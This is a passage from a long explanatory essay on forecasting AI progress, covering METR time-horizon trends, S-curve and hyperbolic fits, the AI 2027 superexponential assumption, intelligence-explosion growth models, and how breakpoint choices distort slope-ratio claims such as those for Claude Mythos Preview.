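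The logarithmic scale suits these data better because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. On the raw scale, the newest models carry the most weight but also have the largest errors. For example, the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon ran from 81 to 411 minutes. The apparent bend also falls in a range with few tasks. *How to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the old task set had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, so one or two extra successes could move a horizon noticeably.

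The same post raises the opposite suspicion, that METR's exponential comes from the logistic curve used to turn each model's successes and failures into a horizon. A METR employee replied that many other success curves give the same trend. Fithian, who reanalysed the data and does not dispute the exponential growth, notes that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The growth over time is therefore an empirical finding, whatever shape it eventually takes.

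Ge and colleagues also built a model with a mechanism. In it, a system's horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The fitted midpoint for base ability is 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The midpoint for reasoning is 6 June 2026. On this account, the growth from larger models and more data was running out when reasoning models arrived, and reasoning kept total ability rising.

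The idea behind this is sound because the relative growth rate of a product is the sum of the relative growth rates of its factors. A product of several S-curves therefore keeps growing as long as one of the factors does. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for evenly spaced midpoints, in which growth is exponential before the first midpoint, slows in steps between the first and last, and then stops. To sustain the exponential, someone has to keep adding factors, which in practice means new breakthroughs.

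The dates are much less certain. The estimated midpoint for reasoning falls more than six months after the last model in the data, so the estimate relies on only the left half of an S-curve and about 14 months of reasoning models. Such data can't separate the ceiling from the midpoint.

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between each curve and the data. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

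| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | Probability of the task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Error in the logarithm | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves) | Probability of the task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
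| Two-part model with exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve scores best on the one measure that it alone was fitted to minimise. It also has one more parameter than the exponential, and every score in the table comes from the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair. A better test is to predict data that were not used for fitting, as in Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves. A typical error of 5 minutes is also suspiciously small when the interval for a single model spans more than 300 minutes, so the curve is probably fitting noise.

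None of this undermines the paper's stated purpose, which was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". Ge and colleagues do not offer a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their two-part model and METR's line give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, after which their model levels off while METR's line continues to grow exponentially.

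### What the later models refute

The single S-curve failed quickly. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its list, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same task set. That is well above a ceiling of 200 minutes, but the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this model's result alone could not rule out that ceiling.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR measured it on the enlarged task set, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. A fair comparison should therefore raise the ceiling by about as much, to 310 minutes (about 5.2 hours). The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, just above that ceiling. For Claude Mythos Preview, the lower end is 8.5 hours. After that model, it is no longer reasonable to think that the horizon had passed its inflection point in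 June 2025.

The two-part model needs a separate test because it predicted that growth would continue into the summer of 2026. Extending METR's seven-month trend from one hour in March 2025 gives a horizon of five or six hours in July 2026, and the two-part model's prediction was close to that. By then, the model has reasoning just past its midpoint and base ability nearly flat, so the total could roughly double at most, to perhaps ten or twelve hours. Recent AI models can complete some of METR's new week-long tasks, which are three or four times as long as that limit. The comparison is inexact because the tasks changed, but the gap is larger than the shifts from METR's January revision.

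The original exponential forecast was also too low, though by less than the S-curve. With a doubling time of seven months, it predicted that the best systems would have time horizons of four or five hours by May 2026, when METR listed Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Ge and colleagues were right that forecasts from these data are fragile, and the error in their own S-curve is good evidence of it.

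The later models have not refuted the idea of stacked S-curves either, because its proponents can add a third factor for whatever method came after reasoning, refit the curve and get a higher ceiling. But a forecasting model that can be adjusted to fit any new result gives little warning of a plateau. It predicts one only if the breakthroughs stop, and Ge and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to judge whether they will.

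Growth might also be levelling off in some kinds of work and not in others. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some abilities still improving exponentially, but judgement lagging behind coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. From June to October, the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's chart would predict. These figures don't cleanly measure a plateau, because staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, whereas METR's test keeps its tasks fixed. But they are a reason not to treat the failure of one S-curve on software tasks as evidence about all work.

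### Evidence from outside the curve

An analyst who knows the ceiling from another source only has to estimate k and m, which is no harder than fitting an exponential. Epidemics are the classic example. Cases grow exponentially at first, but the number of people who can catch the disease limits the total, and a census can provide that number before growth slows.

Plateaus are harder to forecast in technology. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the airspeed record as an example. An engineer could work out the limit of each type of engine, but the record kept rising through three or four generations of them. It stopped at around 3,500 km/h because no one had enough reason to pay for the next generation, so forecasting the plateau required economics as well as physics.

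For AI, the corresponding evidence concerns computing power, data and money. Suppose that chips, electricity and budgets allow a hundredfold increase in computing power, and that each doubling of the time horizon requires twice as much of it. Then log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings remain, which would take the horizon from 16 hours to 1,600, or nearly ten working months. If each doubling requires four times as much, only 3.3 remain, and the horizon stops at 160 hours, just under one working month. These numbers are invented, but the calculation uses facts that are not in the chart, such as construction schedules and the cost of data centres. The weak point is the assumption about how much computing power each doubling requires, which is also extrapolated from a trend and can change with better algorithms.

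*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If so, progress could slow when budgets stop growing so fast, even if researchers hit no technical limit. A curve fitted to release dates can't predict that slowdown because it doesn't account for those inputs.

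The limits on data are harder to estimate. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. This is a reason to expect AI capability at such work to level off at a lower point, at least until someone finds another training method. Researchers have repeatedly found new ways to generate training data, but no one knows how long they can keep doing so.

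According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, forecasters who study these inputs in detail expect AI to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years, and possibly faster after that if AI speeds up its own development. The essay also cites earlier forecasters who predicted plateaus too soon. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for solar power. These failures are hand-picked, so they show that the mistake is easy to make but not how often people make it.

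For those who distrust the detailed models, the essay proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend of unknown cause will last about as long again as it already has. If the trend began in 2019, the median estimate is that it will last another seven years. Under the usual mathematical form of the rule, a trend of age a has a chance of s / (a + s) of ending within a further time s, so the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The result depends on when the trend began. If reasoning models started a new trend in September 2024, it would have had less than two years of history, and the same formula would put the chance above 50%.

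## Curves that reach infinity on a date

Fitting an S-curve too early can produce a ceiling that isn't there. Fitting a hyperbola to the same data can produce an infinity that isn't there, often less than a year away. The simplest hyperbola is

y = C / (t_c − t)

where t_c is the date on which y becomes infinite and C sets the scale. Whenever the time left, t_c − t, falls by half, y doubles, which is why infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

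### Why the date recedes

The relative growth rate of this curve is the reciprocal of the time left:

(dy/dt) / y = 1 / (t_c − t)

Anyone who assumes a hyperbola can therefore turn a growth rate into a date. Unfortunately this works with any growth rate, including the constant rate of an exponential, which is ln 2 / T for a doubling time T. Suppose that the data are purely exponential, and that an analyst picks the hyperbola with the same level and growth rate as the data at the latest point. Setting the two rates equal gives

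t_c − t = T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 T

For a doubling time of 7 months, the curve reaches infinity in 10 months. This is true whether the horizon is one minute or one year, because C absorbs the level of the data. An analyst who repeats the calculation later also gets 10 months, counted from the later date. The table follows an exponential that starts at one hour in March 2025.

| Date of the calculation | Horizon on the exponential | Predicted date of infinity |
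|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | January 2026 |
| October 2025 | 2 hours | August 2026 |
| May 2026 | 4 hours | March 2027 |
| December 2026 | 8 hours | October 2027 |

A plot of 1/y shows why the error occurs. For a hyperbola, 1/y is a straight line that falls to zero on the date t_c. For an exponential, 1/y halves every doubling time, so it flattens out without ever reaching zero. The matched hyperbola is a tangent to that curve, and every such tangent reaches zero 1.44 doubling times after the point where it touches the curve. With enough data, an analyst can check whether the points follow the straight line or bend away from it.

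Any uncertainty in the doubling time also makes the false date uncertain. For METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days (since 2019, 2023 and 2024), the matching hyperbolas reach infinity after 283, 189 and 128 days. Other ways of matching give other distances. For example, a hyperbola drawn through two points one doubling apart reaches infinity one doubling time after the second point. But if the data are exponential and the method stays the same, the date moves one month later for every month that passes.

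Analysts often use a more general form, y = C / (t_c − t)^q. A larger exponent q makes the final rise less abrupt and puts the false date further away, at 1.44 · q · T.

### The same fault in Padé fractions

Mathematicians meet this problem in Padé approximation, which replaces a function with a fraction of two polynomials. They choose the coefficients so that the fraction agrees with the function at one point in its value, its slope, its curvature and as many further derivatives as possible. A fraction becomes infinite where its denominator is zero, at what mathematicians call a pole. The function e^x has no poles at all, but several of its Padé fractions do:

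| Degree of top and bottom | Fraction for e^x | Real pole at x = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 / (1 − x) | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | (2 + x) / (2 − x) | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | (12 + 6x + x²) / (12 − 6x + x²) | none |
| 3 and 3 | (120 + 60x + 12x² + x³) / (120 − 60x + 12x² − x³) | 4.64 |

The fraction in the top row is the matched hyperbola again, because it agrees with e^x in level and slope, and its pole at x = 1 corresponds to 1.44 doubling times. Matching the curvature as well moves the pole to x = 2. At higher orders, only fractions of odd degree have a real pole, and it keeps moving out, to x = 4.64 at degree 3 and x = 7.29 at degree 5.

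By contrast, the tangent function really does become infinite, at x = π/2, or about 1.5708. The nearest poles of its successive Padé fractions are at 1.732, 1.581 and 1.5712, so the estimate gets closer to the true value with each extra piece of information.

This suggests checking whether the forecast date of infinity stays about the same when the curve is given an extra parameter, or when it is refitted without the latest data. The second check is more practical for AI trends. Padé fractions use exact derivatives, whereas a time horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and with data on only a few dozen AI models, an extra parameter may fit only noise.

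### A hyperbola fitted to METR's horizons

Soon after METR measured GPT-5, a forum user called Valentin2026 tried the hyperbola on its data. The post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, took its motive from physics, where some quantities grow without limit as a material approaches a critical point. Valentin2026 fitted curves with several values of q and reported that even the simplest, with q = 1, had a mean squared error three times smaller than the exponential's. The curves gave these dates:

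| Exponent q | Date of infinity | Days after the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 181 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 193 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 195 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 196 |

Another user, gjm, read the code and found the same flaw as in Ge and colleagues' comparison of an S-curve with METR's exponential. The code fitted the hyperbolas to the horizon itself and the exponential to its logarithm, then scored all the curves on their errors in the horizon. When gjm fitted the exponential the same way as the hyperbolas, its total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. Valentin2026 confirmed the mistake and added a correction at the top of the post, saying that the idea still had no experimental confirmation.

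The dates look like the artefact. gjm's exponential grows at a rate of 1.84 a year, doubling every 137 days. If the data were purely exponential at that rate, each increase of 1 in q would push the matched date back by 1.44 × 137, or about 198 days. The steps in the table are 181 to 196 days and approach that value.

Valentin2026 also found that the fit kept improving as q rose, but ruled out values above 3, partly because exponents in physics are usually close to 1. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the hyperbola approaches an exponential as q grows and t_c moves away in proportion. A fit that improves with every increase in q is therefore evidence for the exponential.

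Three of the five dates have now passed. Five days after the third, METR published the update in which the best models had a long but finite horizon, completing tasks of about a working week. In the post, Valentin2026 took an infinite horizon to mean that an AI could do any cognitive task that a professional software engineer can do, and distinguished this from being capable of research breakthroughs.

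### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Valentin2026 noticed that the date for q = 3 almost coincided with a much older prediction. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to the population of the world. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, supposed that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at overcoming natural hazards and grows faster per head. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained, by least squares,

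N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t in years. The typical deviation from the data was about 7%. The exponent came out at 0.990, give or take 0.009, which is almost the simple hyperbola, and the date at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That decimal corresponds to 13 November 2026. The population's doubling time was always about half the time left. (The article prints a factor of 0.445, but its own formula gives 0.50.) Since technology had always kept up with the number of mouths, they wrote, people would not starve but would "be squeezed to death".

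Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date was stable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years using the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If population had been growing exponentially at a constant rate, the predicted date would have moved later by more than a thousand years between Charlemagne and 1960. They measured the errors against their 1960 estimate rather than an observed event, which weakens the comparison, but it is still good evidence that growth had been faster than exponential for a very long time. The economist Michael Kremer later found the same pattern in data covering a longer period, with a growth rate roughly proportional to population.

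The pattern broke almost as soon as the article appeared, when the population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). Yet the formula kept giving good estimates for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population fell behind it from about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still ahead of the formula in 1994. The formula gives between 5.6 and 5.7 billion for that year, close to the actual figure, so whether population had fallen behind by then depends on small differences between population estimates.

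After that the gap widened. For mid-2024 the formula gives 76 billion people, but the actual population was 8.2 billion. The birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960. HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026* puts the population at about 8.3 billion and cites a United Nations projection of a peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The formula's failure showed up slowly in the population totals. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3% a year, although the actual rate had never gone much above 2% and had been falling since the 1960s. Anyone comparing growth rates could have seen the break within a decade or two, while the totals still fit the formula well. If the predicted date holds still as data arrive, the stability check can rule out the exponential artefact, but it can't guarantee that the cause of the acceleration will last. Here, population growth had sped up because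 death rates fell while birth rates stayed high, and it slowed once birth rates fell too.

### The superexponential assumption in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of the forecasts behind it extended METR's time horizon until AI systems reached the level of a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave roughly 40% weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They started it from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The doubling times form a geometric series:

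4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity after 45 months. It belongs to the same family as the hyperbolas above, with an exponent q of about 6.6. The model also included a separate speed-up from AI helping with research, which made the date earlier.

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the starting horizon does not appear in this sum. A curve that started at a nanosecond would still reach a horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder still came out in 2026.

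titotal's best argument is about the data. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 points, each with three adjustable parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. One was AI 2027's curve, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last, and it reached infinity by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. So even someone who is certain that growth is accelerating cannot get the infinity from these data, and has to bring it in as an assumption. titotal went on to draw six curves that a determined forecaster could defend, with superhuman coders arriving in under a year, in ten years or never.

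The forecasters agreed that many curves fit, and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for theirs. They also conceded that their thinking on the superexponential was underdeveloped when they published. Correcting several errors that titotal and another critic had found moved the median date in one version of the forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. But they kept the superexponential curve, and said they should have given it more weight.

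A good reply to the nanosecond objection is that the doubling time depends on how capable the systems are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the starting doubling time. The absurd result came from changing only the horizon. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each earlier doubling took longer than the next, the horizon would have been 15 nanoseconds about 160 years before it was 15 minutes.

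Their main argument for the curve is that the time horizon is defined in human working time. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length can succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon has no upper limit. If such an AI arrives after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They added that long projects rely mostly on a few general skills, such as planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these for a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year project, so later doublings should be easier.

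titotal doubted this last step, because language models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. The argument from the definition is stronger, but it doesn't say when the acceleration begins. The horizon could follow an exponential for years and shoot up only at the end. The authors thought so sharp a change unlikely, but Eli Lifland, one of them, guessed that substantial acceleration would set in at horizons of weeks to months, and that the 10% rule was too aggressive for shorter ones. Their argument thus supports an eventual infinity in METR's measure without supporting 45 months or any other particular date.

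An infinite horizon would also be less dramatic than it sounds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with another measure, the average time between a system's failures. Suppose an AI's failure rate falls from 4% of tasks to 3%, 2%, 1% and finally zero. The average number of tasks per failure then rises from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and infinity. This is an exact hyperbola, though the failure rate has only fallen steadily to zero. Ord considers METR's horizon a measure of roughly this kind. If it became infinite, the AI would be perfectly reliable at the sort of task in the test, but might still lack abilities that the test leaves out.

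### The theoretical case for runaway growth

There is also a reason to expect real acceleration that does not depend on fitting curves to test results. AI systems can do AI research, and better systems can do it better. Ord's paper, which the research organisation Forethought published, begins with the equation that economists commonly use for such feedback:

dA/dt = k · A^r

In this model, the level of a technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^r, where r describes the returns. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and slower than exponential if r is below 1. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity after a time of 1.44 · T / (r − 1), where T is the current doubling time. The curve is a simple hyperbola when r = 2. With a doubling time of 7 months, A reaches infinity in 10 months if r = 2, in more than 8 years if r = 1.1 and in 84 years if r = 1.01. An analyst would therefore have to know r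 very precisely to name a date.

Whether r exceeds 1 depends on a contest between two effects. In a standard model by the economist Charles Jones, progress depends on the amount of research labour L and on how much people have already discovered:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research and A is the efficiency of its software, the amount of labour is computing power multiplied by A. Each gain in efficiency adds researchers, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, A then reaches infinity in finite time, even with fixed computing power. *Efficiency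 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the same kind of threshold in a related model, where the curve reaches infinity in finite time above the threshold, grows at a constant rate on it and grows at a falling rate below it.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimated which side of the threshold AI falls on by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. It used the number of human researchers as a measure of effort and concluded that software has probably improved faster, which would put AI above the threshold. If so, the first systems able to take over AI development completely could produce far more capable ones within months. However, the computing power available for experiments also grew over those years. If that explains much of the improvement, adding researchers without adding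 computers would achieve less than the estimate implies.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In its simulation, with complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, the curve reaches infinity within six years. As with AI 2027, the infinity follows from the equations once the parameters pass the threshold, so the result is only as reliable as the estimates of those parameters.

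**Faster than exponential, but never infinite.** Ord's main objection to these models is that the equation with a fixed power r forces a choice. Any growth faster than exponential has to end in infinity. Other equations don't have this property. If dA/dt is a function f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of the time spent on every small step up:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

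Growth reaches infinity on a date only if this integral is finite. It is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A · log A, although growth in the second case is still faster than any exponential. With A², which gives the simple hyperbola, the doubling times are T, T/2, T/4, T/8 and so on, and they add up to 2T. With A · log A they shrink roughly as T, T/2, T/3, T/4, and their sum grows without limit. If T is 7 months in this second case, the first thousand doublings take a little over four years, but A is finite at every moment.

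Such growth could arise if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil considered this form more plausible than one that ends in infinity. Shrinking doubling times alone therefore do not show that a measure will become infinite on some date. If a measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its doubling time would keep shrinking but it would never become infinite.

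**The length of one cycle.** Equations like these treat feedback as instantaneous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. If it is fixed at, say, three months, only four cycles fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite however large the steps are. Reaching infinity by a given date requires infinitely many cycles before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total length of the cycles to stay finite.

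In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how growth could reach infinity on a date. If AI researchers run on computers and their work doubles the speed of computers, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next half a year, so that speed reaches infinity after four years. Whether there is such a date depends on how fast the cycles shorten. If the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, the total time has no limit, so there is no date at which capability reaches infinity, even if each cycle multiplies it by a huge and growing factor. If the cycles shorten only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the total time is finite, and capability can reach infinity even when each cycle adds less than the last, as long as the additions sum to infinity.

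Real cycles seem unlikely to shrink to zero. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, delays are shortest in the software loop, where developers train new models, and longest in chip production, where companies have to build factories. Ord notes that some loops take only seconds, such as an AI improving its own scaffold, but doubts that these could make much progress while the model itself stayed the same. Ord therefore expects growth to start as an exponential at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the cycle, settle into a much steeper exponential once the cycle can get no shorter, and finally level off. The faster growth that METR examined at Anthropic could be part of the accelerating phase or a single step from one exponential to another.

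Limits on improvement could end the acceleration sooner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the strength of the feedback as a ratio, R = g/σ, where g is the gain from using better AI in research and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each advance sets off a larger one when R is above 1, but the effect dies down when R is below 1. If capability x has an effective limit X, then σ = β/(X − x), where β is a constant, and R falls towards zero as x approaches the limit. With invented values of g = 0.5, β = 1 and X = 10, R falls from 5 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 8. The acceleration up to that point would be real, and a hyperbola might fit it well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise expects frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before the date of infinity.

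Growth can be dangerous without approaching infinity. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of human-paced progress into one without changing the shape of the curve. Whether growth ends in infinity depends on f(A) at levels of capability that no one has reached, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Returns above 1 are some evidence for it. Ord would also look at how quickly and how far the cycle can shorten, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

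## Start dates, breakpoints and missing models

Most claims that AI progress has sped up come from fitting one straight line to older models and another to recent models on a logarithmic chart, then comparing the slopes. When there are only a few recent models, a single wrong score or the date chosen to divide the data can determine whether progress appears to have sped up.

### One error in a short window

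In an ordinary least-squares fit, a point's pull on the slope depends on its distance in time from the middle of the window. An error exactly in the middle moves the line up or down without tilting it, while an error at either end tilts it the most. For n evenly spaced points, an error e in the last one changes the slope by

6e / (n(n + 1)) per step

On a chart scaled in doublings, a factor-of-two error is e = 1. Suppose the true doubling time is 7 months and a new model arrives every quarter, so the line should rise by 3/7, or 0.43, of a doubling per step. With four points, if the last horizon is measured at twice its true value, the error adds 6/20, or 0.30, to the slope. The slope becomes 0.73, and the estimated doubling time falls to 4.1 months. With eight points, the same error adds only 6/72, or 0.08, and the estimated doubling time is 5.9 months.

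| Quarterly points | Span of the window | Doubling time if the last horizon is twice too high | Doubling time if the last horizon is half its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 months | 4.1 months | 23.3 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 5.3 months | 10.5 months |
| 8 | 21 months | 5.9 months | 8.7 months |
| 12 | 33 months | 6.4 months | 7.7 months |

The effect of an error in the last point shrinks roughly with the square of the number of points. A forecaster who refits the last four points every quarter could report a doubling time of four months in one quarter and almost two years in another, even though AI progress had not changed. An error in the first point shifts the slope by the same amount in the opposite direction, so a window that opens on an unusually weak model is as misleading as one that closes on an unusually strong one.

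In practice every point has some error. If each horizon has an independent error that stays within a factor of two 95% of the time, and the true doubling time is 7 months, a trend fitted to four quarterly points could show anything from no growth to a doubling time of 3.5 months. Eight points narrow the range to 5.2–10.8 months. These ranges overstate the uncertainty for most of METR's chart, because models that take the same tasks share much of their error, and shared errors don't change the slope. They overstate it less for the newest models, whose horizons depend on a few very long tasks that provide almost no information about GPT-4.

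### METR's doubling times by start date

The table gives the doubling times that METR published in January 2026 for three start dates, with 95% intervals where it reported them.

| Start of the window | Old set of 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
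| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Moving the start date from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by about a third on either set of tasks. Changing the set of tasks shortens it by about a fifth with either start date, and the uncertainty about human working times that ErnestScribbler examined changed it by less than a tenth. The start date has the largest effect of the three. METR's intervals reflect only the sampling of tasks and attempts, so they don't include uncertainty about the start date.

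All three windows also include the newest models, so one batch of strong recent results shortens all three doubling times, and the last one most. An analyst should not count the agreement between the three estimates as three separate findings.

A trend estimated from a short window can still turn out to be right. METR noted in its original study that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate relied on only six data points. With six quarterly points, a single factor-of-two error is enough to turn a doubling time of 7 months into 5.3, so a reasonable reader could have dismissed the apparent speed-up in March 2025. Later models confirmed it, with doubling times since 2024 of 2.9 months on the enlarged task set and 3.6 on the old one. The post still forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027,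 once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

### Breakpoints chosen after the fact

A more direct way to measure a change of pace is to split the trend at a breakpoint and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 1 means the pace did not change.

If the analyst fixes the breakpoint before looking at the data, an ordinary significance test is adequate. At the 5% level, it falsely detects a break in one in 20 straight trends. Trying many dates and reporting the most striking one raises the false alarm rate. With ten independent tries, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring breakpoints share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, though still well above 5%.

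A search for the sharpest break also tends to land on the largest upward error, because the ratio is highest when the break comes just before a model whose score happens to be too high. A fair test has to compare the observed ratio with the largest ratio that the same search would find in a straight trend with the same amount of noise. To pass, the ratio must be much larger than it would need to be for a date fixed beforehand.

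There are two ways around the problem. One is to base the break on something other than the scores, as Epoch AI did in April when it gave reasoning models their own trend line. The other is to treat a break found in today's data as a hypothesis and test it on future models. Something close to this second test has since happened with Anthropic's models.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a slope ratio in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card reports a developer's tests of a new model). The ratio uses AECI, which puts about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal. For its own trend, Anthropic took each Claude model in its best configuration and kept only those that beat every earlier one. It then fitted two lines that meet at a breakpoint,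 repeating the fit with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break was placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The early slopes are almost identical, so the difference comes almost entirely from the late segment, which in the second case contains little besides Mythos Preview.

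A simple calculation shows why the ratio is so sensitive. Suppose that a model scores d points above the old trend, that the old trend rises by s points a year and that the break came T years ago. A new line that leaves the old one at the break must rise by s·T + d to reach the model, so

slope ratio = 1 + d / (s·T)

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which it had fitted to eight models up to Opus 4.6. The same score then gives very different ratios:

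| Time since the assumed break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.1 |
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

Anthropic's published ratios differ slightly from these because it fitted its lines to all the points. They show the same pattern, and the ratio grows without limit as the break approaches the new model. Months ahead of schedule is a steadier measure because it doesn't depend on where the break is placed. Progress of 5.8 points takes about five months at the old rate, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead.

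Anthropic published the ratios for all three breakpoints, not just the most dramatic one. It also recalculated the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. But it introduced the slope test with the same model that bent the curve, so the test was not fixed in advance. Anthropic also acknowledged that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method.

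The score itself is also uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to pin down Mythos Preview's level. Anthropic drew its error bars by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Unless Anthropic rescaled the spread, these bars are probably too short. Leaving out a random fifth of the data moves a statistic that behaves like an average only about half as much as drawing a fresh set would.

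### A jump or a change of slope

One model after the break is not enough to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. If growth had run at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025, a new model in April 2026 would be about 6 points above the old line. A model that had jumped ahead while growth stayed at the old rate could be just as far above it. The two explanations would diverge by October 2026, when the faster trend would be 12 points above the old line and the jump would still have added only 6.

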